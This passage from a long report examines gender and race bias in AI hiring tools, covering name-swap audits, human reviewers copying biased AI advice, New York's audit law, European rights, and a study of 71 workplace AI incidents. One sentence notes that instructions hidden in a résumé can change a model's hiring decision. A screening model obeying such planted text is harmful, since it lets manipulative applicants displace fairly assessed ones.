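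Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed the names among applications of different quality, and the share of requests that the models described as a bias check fell to 2%. They also asked for ratings and yes-or-no decisions on single applications, and covered loans and emergency care as well as jobs. None of 36 planned comparisons by race and sex showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. This is the best evidence that some recent models have little or no bias linked to names. But it rests on only 12 invented profiles in each field, and the rankings could have missed small gaps.

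The same researchers nearly reported a bias that didn't exist. In a side test with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score much lower than white ones, but the Black names had accidentally gone to weaker applications. The gap disappeared when every application carried names from each group equally often.

An applicant's place in the list mattered too. Among four applicants, the one listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any difference by race or sex in the study. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found the reverse in *Can AI Judge You?*, an audit of whether four other models were ready for use in hiring. All four were more likely to pick the stronger of two résumés when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first.

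Researchers could mistake either effect for sex bias if they always listed the woman first. They avoid this by randomizing the order or trying every order. An employer who pastes several résumés into a chatbot probably does neither, and may reject someone because of where her résumé came in the list.

Roy and colleagues also tested names, though their main comparison was by caste. They found no significant difference on average between surnames from India's protected castes and tribes and other surnames. But individual scores could differ sharply. One model gave a weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Such differences occurred in both directions, so they can cancel out in the average while still putting individual applicants at a disadvantage.

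Name-swap tests can also miss bias if they record only yes-or-no decisions. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the engineer every time. A moderate penalty for a name could likewise lower an applicant's score without changing the decision.

### Why models might favor women

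The most common explanation is alignment, the extra training that developers give a model to make its answers helpful and acceptable. In one widespread form, people rate sample answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters give low ratings to answers that belittle women, the training could overcorrect an old bias against women and create one in their favor.

Gao and colleagues found some support for this. Models that favored women also tended to favor Black applicants, as one would expect if the same training affected both. The newest OpenAI model they tested was neutral on gender and race, which could mean that developers have since learned to avoid overshooting. In the Japanese experiment, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama favored women less than three commercial American models with extensive alignment training did.

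The evidence for this theory is circumstantial. None of these audits ran the obvious test, which is to compare the same model before and after alignment, and Hoffstedde and colleagues caution that their design can't establish a cause. Alignment also doesn't easily explain why models that preferred to hire women recommended paying them less. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that their hiring questions may have revealed only a shallow preference and missed deeper biases. If so, a developer could make a model's answers look fair on familiar questions without changing how it responds to less familiar ones.

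### Whether a human reviewer would notice

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this offers. They asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 kinds of job, with advice that appeared to come from an AI. The researchers wrote this advice themselves so they could control how biased it was.

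In the experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants saw five applicants and picked three to interview. Two were white men, two were men of one other race, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Each participant chose once without advice and three times with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

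Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the advice favored one race, people favored that race too, whichever it was. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. Even people who thought the advice was poor or unimportant were sometimes swayed by it.

The result is less surprising given what each participant could see. The four main applicants were equally qualified, so no single recommendation was wrong, and accepting it was defensible. The bias was visible only in the pattern of recommendations. A human reviewer may well catch an AI that recommends someone without the necessary license, but is much less likely to catch one that keeps choosing men from equally qualified applicants, because that requires seeing the totals by group.

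All the applicants in the experiment were men, so it tested only racial bias and is limited as evidence about women. People might resist a bias against women more readily than a racial one, or less readily. The participants were also online volunteers with no stake in whom they chose. Professional recruiters have more experience but also more applications to get through.

This experiment still bears on the dispute over whether recruiters used Amazon's tool. If people behave as they did in the experiment, recruiters could have passed on some of the tool's bias just by looking at its recommendations.

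Employers could ask reviewers to choose before they see the AI's choice. This might help, because people who had no advice chose equally between groups, but Wilson and colleagues did not test that order. They found that taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit stereotypes about race and status, a modest gain compared with the influence of the advice.

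### Trials against human recruiters

Even a biased model could be an improvement if the recruiters it replaces are more biased. The best evidence on this for women comes from *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment in technology recruitment. The researchers advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview with no interviewer present, a live online interview or no interview.

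Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the interviews. The tool scored women higher than the recruiters did, and men lower. The share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher.

That gap could mean either that the recruiters undervalued women or that the tool overvalued them. Avery and colleagues looked at applicants' careers a year later and found that the tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day and depended heavily on an applicant's first answer. These results favor the tool, but whether someone has a job a year later depends on other employers' decisions. If those employers use similar software, the tool's scores may partly be predicting how that software judges applicants.

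Compared with no interview, a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 45 percentage points, while a live interview cut it by 17. The recorded interview itself put women off, and they were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete it. In a separate experiment, people said they expected more competition and less fairness from recorded interviews.

The two effects work in opposite directions. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 43% of the men and 38% of the women complete the recording, women make up 47% of those left. If recruiters would shortlist women in that same proportion, the tool's shortlist might be 57% women. The women who finish have a better chance with the tool than with recruiters, but 620 of the 1,000 women have already dropped out. An employer that looked only at the shortlist would conclude that the process had worked well for women.

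A much larger trial tested AI as the interviewer, with people judging the applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company whose applicants spoke to a human recruiter, an AI voice or whichever they chose. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the company received 70,884 applications and that the main comparison covers the 53,660 that the researchers assigned directly to a human or an AI.

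Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still there after 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive, and suggest that the AI's more consistent interviews gave recruiters more useful information.

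These figures cover all applicants together, so they don't show whether women gained more or less than men. The trial's most direct evidence on sex discrimination is a survey in which, Jabarian told Chicago Booth, applicants reported gender discrimination half as often after an AI interview as after a human one. That is encouraging, since an interviewer's remarks can be discriminatory. But applicants can report only what they notice, and they could not see how the recruiter later compared them with others. The trial did not test whether AI can judge interviews fairly, though it is good evidence that AI can conduct them well.

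Most name-swap tests imitate using a general chatbot to reject résumés, which neither trial did. The comparison with human recruiters is less direct in these tests. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points in favor of white-sounding names was larger than the 1.6 points in the Fortune 500 experiment, while most newer models had smaller gaps in the other direction. Both kinds of test measure how often an applicant gets a "yes", but only an employer's callback takes up someone's time.

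### What a laboratory test leaves out

When employers use these models, a vendor has usually added its own instructions, and the employer sets the cut-off and decides whether the model scores applicants, compares them or says yes or no. Each of these choices changed the results in at least one of the experiments above. The vendor may also replace the model with a newer version, and an audit of the old version may not apply to the new one.

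Invented résumés are tidier than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues switched to real, anonymous résumés, the models picked the better-qualified applicant nine percentage points less often on average. Real applicants can also try to manipulate the software. Roy and colleagues showed that instructions hidden in a résumé can change a model's decision unless the system guards against them.

The most important gap is in the name-swap test, which changes only the name, even though real men's and women's résumés differ in other ways too. A program that deducts points for a year out of work would pass the test, even if it rejected more women because more of them had taken a year out. Amazon's models could also have passed, because the word "women's" would have lowered the score of a women's chess club captain under either name.

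An employer can check for both possibilities by swapping names in the system it uses and then calculating the impact ratio for its real applicants. An outside researcher can usually do only the name swap, and often only on the underlying model. A rejected woman can't do either, and she can't learn from a published result about a similar model whether the one used on her résumé lowered her score.

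## Laws that require audits, notice and explanation in New York and Europe

New York City makes some employers publish the impact ratio of their screening software, a figure that rejected applicants can't calculate for themselves. The city enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. European law relies less on published figures. It lets people ask how a company reached a decision about them, and in some countries it gives employees' representatives a say in how their employer selects staff.

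### What New York employers must publish

Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to assess people for hiring or promotion, whether in screening or in the final decision. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The law protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so it doesn't cover software that searches for candidates or, like Facebook's, chooses who sees an advertisement.

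The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses the score to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. For example, the law applies if an employer bases 34% of its decision on the software's score and 33% each on an interview and a work sample. It would no longer apply if the employer moved two points of weight from the software to the interview, a change applicants would hardly notice.

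Before using such a tool, and every year afterwards, the employer must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that for tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This can miss a disparity among the top scorers. If 900 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and 97 of them are men, then 10.8% of the men and 3% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.28.

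The employer must post a summary on its website with the ratios, the source of the data and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, which are central to the cases against Workday and Intuit.

Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city, at least 10 business days before using the tool, of the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The agency's guide requires only instructions for requesting an accommodation under other laws, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out. The employer doesn't have to offer everyone a human reviewer.

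Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

### A search of 391 employers

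In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for information on 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

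The researchers drew most of the sample from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so employers of hourly workers may behave differently. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent by email.

The study can't show whether the 95% of employers with no posted audit report broke the law. An employer that posts nothing might not use hiring software, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply to its software. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere the students didn't look. Or it might have an audit with bad results that it doesn't want to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law because they don't know whether the law applies to it.

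The compliance rate could therefore be almost anything. If 90 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, 18 audits would mean 20% of them complied. If only 20 did, the rate would be 90%.

Each employer initially decides whether the law applies to it. Two employers with identical software can correctly reach opposite answers, because the test depends on how much weight each gives the score. An outsider would have to know how each company's recruiters make decisions to check those answers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law.

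In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the Cornell study began, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

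An employer has a good reason not to publish a bad audit result, because publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. The city fine it risks by not publishing is probably much smaller than the cost of such a lawsuit.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, from 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

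This finding is compatible with the earlier one because the two studies counted different things. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios. If one ratio out of 30 is below 0.8, the audit counts toward the 53%, even though 97% of its ratios are above the threshold.

The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing all women with all men. This is mildly reassuring about bias against women as a group, but employers may have withheld the audits with the worst results.

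Missing data makes even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several they outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool passes 30% of 400 men and 30% of 400 women, and the audit leaves out 200 people who didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 120 out of 600, or 20%, and the ratio would fall from 1.0 to 0.67.

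On that worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the others. City rules forbid auditors from inferring people's sex or race to fill the gaps.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about real hiring. The rules let auditors use test data when there is too little real data, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so readers often can't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city largely lets auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

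### Two complaints in two years

New York City mostly waits for complaints before it investigates. In its guide, the city asks people who complain to name the tool, say what type it is and explain the suspected violation. An applicant who never received a notice will rarely know any of these details.

On December 2, 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general hotline, operators misdirected 75% of them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

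The agency had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including questions about the auditors' independence and the data they used. The agency knew about all 32 because they had published audits and so appeared on lists made by Cornell researchers and the ACLU. Checking only such companies can reveal a bad audit, but not an employer that ignored the law and posted nothing.

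The agency replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and cited its limited resources. It had received two complaints and had not searched for employers that had disclosed nothing, so it would have had little evidence either way. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and review audits more carefully. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller identified.

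Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the main findings agrees with theirs. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to investigate without a complaint, while the comptroller concluded that the agency has this power but rarely uses it.

The agency has since become more aggressive in general. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has gained money, staff and a research division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026 and can issue subpoenas. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. But much of Levine's early work has been about prices and subscriptions, and WilmerHale describes no penalty under Local Law 144.

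### Illinois, California and Colorado

Three states have their own rules, but none requires published audits as New York does. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring, and has banned uses that have a discriminatory effect, including the use of ZIP codes as a proxy. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and make employers keep the records for four years. Colorado repealed its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect. The replacement covers decisions made from January 1, 2027, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It drops the annual impact assessments, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces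 Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Proskauer's *Colorado’s AI law gets major rewrite* calls the new framework far narrower, though it keeps duties on notice, records and human review.

### The right to ask in Europe

In the European Union, an applicant can ask an employer directly what it did with her application. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles anyone to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The company normally has a month to reply, and can take two more if the request is complex. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning should apply to a score that software gives a job applicant.

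Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human review it.

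The word "solely" seems to let employers avoid the rule by having a recruiter glance at each rejection and approve it. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A hiring vendor's score might qualify if recruiters nearly always follow it. But the case concerned lending, and an employer could argue that its recruiters weigh more evidence than a bank does.

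Anyone subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court interpreted this right on February 27, 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit check had led a mobile phone company to refuse a woman a contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. Dun & Bradstreet could instead show how different data about her would have changed the result.

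For a job applicant, such an explanation might be that two more years of experience would have raised her rating from two stars to three. She could then correct a mistake in her work history, or argue that the job doesn't need the experience. Like the reports that applicants want from Eightfold, the explanation would cover only her own rating.

### Hiring duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most hiring software as high-risk. The category includes systems that target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates, or help decide on promotion and dismissal. It is wider than New York's because it covers advertising and doesn't depend on how much weight a recruiter gives the score. The act exempts some software that does only minor tasks, but never software that profiles people, which means processing their data automatically to evaluate them.

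The developer must examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Unlike New York, the EU doesn't require an outside auditor for hiring systems, so the developer assesses its own product. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The employer must also tell applicants that they are subject to the system and, before using it at the workplace, inform the affected workers and their representatives.

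The act also gives people a right to an explanation. An applicant who believes that a decision based on the system's output has harmed her fundamental rights can ask the employer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even if a person made the final choice, so it covers decisions that the word "solely" excludes from the GDPR's rule.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists employment among the uses with the new date, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the date for this category. The amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The right to an explanation depends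 on the same high-risk category, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027 either.

Employers may avoid the duties for longer than that. Under the act's transitional rules, a private company can keep using a system it had before the deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as nobody significantly changes the system's design. Hiring software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, but vendors and regulators could disagree about which changes are significant.

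Since February 2025, the act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job candidates, so an interview product that read emotions from faces would be illegal. The July amendments also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help auditors get the kind of data that was missing from New York's audits and weakened them.

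### What employees can do together

A right to ask for one's own score helps only the people who use it. German employees can act earlier and as a group through a works council, which they elect to represent them in dealings with their employer. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's consent to adopt guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. In workplaces with more than 500 employees, the council can demand that the employer adopt guidelines.

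Germany amended the act in 2021 to clarify that these powers also apply when the employer uses AI to draw up the guidelines. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law now treats hiring an outside expert as necessary and the employer pays, which gives the council a realistic chance of understanding what it is asked to approve.

The council can also see individual applications. In companies with more than 20 employees entitled to vote, the employer must get the council's consent before each hire and show it the applicants' documents, including those of people the employer doesn't plan to hire. A council that saw 200 applications and a shortlist of 40 men would have much of the evidence that a rejected woman lacks. It would still need to know how the software had scored each person, and to care about people who don't yet work there. Many smaller companies have no works council.

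A group can contest a system after the fact, as three unions did in Italy. Deliveroo's riders there booked their shifts through an app, and the company let those with the best records choose first. Riders lost points for reliability if they missed a booked shift or canceled it less than 24 hours ahead, whatever the reason. The unions, all from the CGIL federation, sued, arguing that this penalized riders who went on strike.

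The court in Bologna agreed on December 31, 2020. It found that treating every absence alike was indirect discrimination, since a rider who joined a strike lost access to good shifts in the same way as one who simply didn't turn up. It noted that riders who were ill or caring for a child could lose access too. The company made exceptions in a few cases, such as technical faults in the app, so it could have considered why a rider was absent. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000.

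The unions didn't name any rider who had lost a shift, but Italian law lets certain organizations sue over discrimination against a group when they can't identify individual victims. Deliveroo, which had stopped using the booking system by the time of the ruling, objected that nobody had shown an actual case of discrimination. The court based its decision on how the system's rules worked. Deliveroo hadn't explained in detail how the software calculated the rankings, and the court held that against the company rather than the unions.

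Group cases like this can help applicants. In April 2020 the Court of Justice considered a case, brought under the same Italian law, about a lawyer who said on the radio that he would never hire gay people. It ruled that EU countries may let an association sue even if no recruitment is under way and no victim can be identified. Women's rights groups similarly brought complaints about Meta's job advertisements to equality bodies in the Netherlands and France.

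Applicants can use only some of the other European protections directly. They can use the GDPR's right of access today, and should be able to use the AI Act's right to an explanation from December 2027. They can't vote for the works council or demand that it refuse a guideline, though they benefit if it does. The AI Act's notice to workers' representatives is mainly for people who already have jobs.

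### A tool like Amazon's under both sets of rules

Suppose a company now used software like Amazon's early models to rate engineers applying to its offices in New York and Germany.

| Rule | What the company discloses | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York notice | The qualities the tool assesses | Applicants who live in the city | 10 business days before use |
| New York audit | Impact ratios by sex and race | The public | Before use, then yearly |
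| GDPR | The applicant's data and, for automated decisions, the logic | An applicant who asks | Normally within a month |
| German works council law | Selection guidelines and applicants' documents | The works council | Before adopting the guidelines or hiring |
| AI Act notice | The use of a high-risk system | Applicants, affected workers and their representatives | From December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act explanation | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision | A rejected applicant who asks | From December 2, 2027 |

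In New York, the company might not have to disclose anything. It could conclude that the law didn't apply if its recruiters gave the rating less weight than their own reading of the résumé, as Amazon's recruiters may have done. Regardless of that weight, the law wouldn't cover using the software to search the web for promising people.

If the company did publish an audit, the result could still hide a disparity in one of its models. Amazon had 500 models for different jobs and places, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that the city's guidance appears to call for a single calculation over all the data. Suppose the model for technical jobs passes 30% of 1,000 men and 15% of 200 women, while the model for other jobs passes 30% of 200 men and 30% of 1,000 women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.5 for technical jobs. Over both models together, 360 of 1,200 men and 330 of 1,200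 women pass, a ratio of 0.92.

An explanation under European law might reveal more in this case. If the company told an applicant that her rating would have been a star higher without the word "women's", she would have direct evidence of the fault. But with 50,000 terms in the model, the company could choose from many true explanations, and might tell her instead that she should have listed another programming language. She would also have to know that she could ask, and most rejected applicants have little reason to suspect that one word mattered.

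The German works council would have the best chance of stopping the tool before it harmed anyone, because it could withhold its consent and bring in an expert. But even an expert might not find the penalty quickly among so many models and terms.

### Cost and secrecy

When New York passed its law, Littler, a law firm that represents employers, predicted that many tools would become "challenging, if not infeasible" to use. Some employers did stop using them, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued more broadly that a newer set of city AI bills would burden businesses without enough benefit to consumers, and that small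 companies already struggle with differing state rules.

A New York audit uses simple division, so most of the cost lies in collecting the data and paying the auditor. The city spreads that cost by letting a vendor arrange one audit for its product and letting employers pool their data. It is hard to tell whether employers that give up their software treat applicants better. Wright and colleagues point out that no law makes employers report how their human reviewers treat each group, so discrimination overall could rise or fall.

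Employers also want to protect their secrets, but an impact ratio shows how groups fare under a model without revealing the model's weights. Where an explanation might reveal a trade secret, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires the company to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the individual may see.

Results by group are more sensitive because an opponent could use them in court. Lawmakers could encourage honesty by giving employers some protection from lawsuits based on audits they publish, but this would also take away a remedy from people a biased tool had rejected.

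New York's law depends on other laws to punish discrimination, and the federal part of that system is weakening. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that disparate impact law applies the right test to any screening tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. If federal agencies stop applying that test, employers will have less to fear from publishing a bad ratio, but also less reason to fix the software that produced it.

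Wright and colleagues suggest a simpler fix for the New York law. It could cover any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and the city could collect all the audits in one public place. Employers would find it harder to argue that the law doesn't apply, and regulators could investigate those that use such software but haven't filed an audit.

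## Who gets a harm at work fixed: a study of 71 incidents

Audits, lawsuits and rights to an explanation put pressure on an employer from outside, but the employer still usually decides whether to repair or withdraw its software. Its staff may be able to influence that decision. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) describes how, drawing on 25 joint worker protests over AI between 2010 and 2020, most of them open letters.

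The study divides the handling of a harm into identification, decision and response. Someone identifies a harm, either during ordinary work or in research by the organization's AI ethics staff. Management then decides whether to accept that there is a harm and what to do about it. If everyone agrees, the organization may collect data differently or redesign the product. If workers think the decision is wrong, they may go public alone or protest together.

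Amazon's engineers identified the penalty on the word "women's", and the company decided to edit the models and carry on. At St George's, a junior administrator reported the problem in 1984, but his manager told him to keep it confidential. Nothing more happened until two lecturers went to a regulator.

Managers have the most reason to reject a complaint when accepting it would cost the company money. Ten of the 25 protests were about particular corporate contracts. Others followed Google's removal in 2020 of Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team. She had submitted a paper criticizing a kind of language model central to the company's search business.

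Workers claim a say in these decisions on three grounds: the system affects them, they made it, or they know it well enough to see what could go wrong. British Uber drivers made the first argument in 2020, when they sued over software that fired drivers. Microsoft employees made the second in 2018, when they asked the company not to bid for a military computing contract. A group that included 14 AT&T employees made the third in 1986, when it told President Reagan that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defense would be too error-prone.

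Amazon's engineers had made the recruiting tool and knew it closely, but the people it judged were the applicants.

### How the study counted fixes

In *No Simple Fix* (2024), the same two researchers, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, tested which workers get a harm fixed. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases built mainly from news reports. Three coders sorted 577 incidents, and at least two agreed on each. The researchers kept the 71 incidents from 2008 to 2023 in which AI harmed workers through their own employer or a platform they relied on for income.

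The researchers counted an incident as fixed if the employer repaired the source of the harm, stopped using the technology or compensated the workers. They counted it as unfixed if they found no evidence of a fix.

They then coded each incident on three main questions:

- Expertise: did the harm fall within the workers' professional knowledge?
- Market power: did the workers' profession require a license or specialized education, or pay more than average?
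- Response: did the workers or their peers act independently of management, by complaining internally, going to the media, taking legal action or protesting together?

The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, which suits sets of cases too small for ordinary statistics. They grouped incidents with the same combination of answers and looked for combinations that usually went with a fix. If two groups differed only in expertise and both usually got a fix, the researchers dropped expertise from the combination and merged the groups.

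The table converts the paper's main percentages into numbers of incidents. Some incidents appear in more than one row.

| What the software did | Workers and their response | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Managed people | Market power, any response | 6 of 7 |
| Managed people | Expertise and market power, internal complaint | 3 of 3 |
| Managed people | No expertise, legal action | 7 of 9 |
| Managed people | No expertise, joint protest | 2 of 3 |
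| Ranked or filtered what people sold or posted | No market power, internal complaint | 4 of 4 |
| Did part of a worker's job | Expertise and market power, no response | 5 of 7 |
| Did part of a worker's job | Neither, no response | 3 of 5 |

### Whether powerful workers do better

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan conclude that AI can reproduce existing inequalities among workers. Their best evidence is that, in cases involving software that manages people, all three successful internal complaints came from workers with both expertise and market power. Workers without expertise mostly got fixes by going to court or to a regulator. The nine legal cases include those of the Deliveroo riders and the make-up artists who took a HireVue interview.

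Those nine cases succeeded almost as often as the seven involving powerful workers. The inequality therefore seems to lie mainly in how much time, money and effort a worker needs to get a fix. An engineer may get one by writing to a manager, while a delivery rider may need a union, a lawyer and several years. A legal settlement also counts as a fix, even if the employer keeps the software.

Power mattered less for the other kinds of software. The four successful internal complaints about ranking and filtering came from people who depended on a platform for their income. In at least two of these cases, the platform had blocked content that its own rules allowed, so it also had an interest in correcting the mistake.

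When software did part of a worker's job, employers often fixed the fault without any response from workers. The news site MSN, for example, used AI to choose a photograph for an article, and the AI picked a photograph of the wrong mixed-race person. Readers could see the error, which embarrassed the company. These cases suggest that an employer's reasons to admit a fault may matter as much as who complains.

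The categories also make it harder to say who counts as powerful. Houston teachers who sued over software that rated their work appear both among workers with market power and among those without expertise. The researchers also coded Stanford's medical residents as lacking expertise in a dispute over an algorithm that gave them only 7 of the first 5,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses, though other coders might reasonably have disagreed.

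### Errors in the paper's figures

The paper's summary table gives an overall fix rate of 26%. That can't be right, because 18 fixes out of 71 would be 25% and 19 would be 27%. The detailed tables, which list the incidents in each group, imply at least 30 fixes.

In this method, coverage normally means the share of all fixed incidents that a combination accounts for, so it can be used to calculate the total number fixed. The combination with 6 fixes has a coverage of 0.182, and 6 divided by 0.182 is 33. The combination with 7 fixes has a coverage of 0.212, which also gives 33. The true overall rate is therefore almost certainly 33 out of 71, or 46%.

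The text of the paper supports this, giving fix rates of 54% for software that did a worker's job, 47% for software that managed people and 43% for software that ranked or filtered. The other three incidents involved misuse of data. The only whole numbers that fit both these percentages and the detailed tables are 13 of 24, 14 of 30 and 6 of 14, which add up to 33 of 68, so none of the three data incidents can have been fixed.

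The study has two smaller errors. The text puts the success rate of legal action by workers without expertise at 86%, but the table gives 0.778, or 7 of 9. The 86% matches the 6 of 7 in a different group. The summary table lists workers as responding in 66% of incidents and not responding in 38%, which adds up to 104%. The correct figure for responses is probably 62%, the sum of the four types of response.

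These corrections make the main finding less dramatic but don't overturn it. A success rate of 6 in 7 would be more than three times an overall rate of 26%, but it is a little less than twice a rate of 46%.

Among the 30 incidents in which software managed people, workers with market power who responded got a fix in 6 of 7, while everyone else got one in 8 of 23, or 35%. This comparison is based on the reconstructed numbers and doesn't appear in the paper.

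If the 14 fixes had been spread at random over the 30 incidents, a group of seven chosen in advance would have included six or more of them about one time in 40. But there are up to 26 possible combinations, because each of the three main conditions can be present, absent or ignored. The paper reports the combinations that did well, and one of them could easily look impressive by chance.

### Amazon as incident 37

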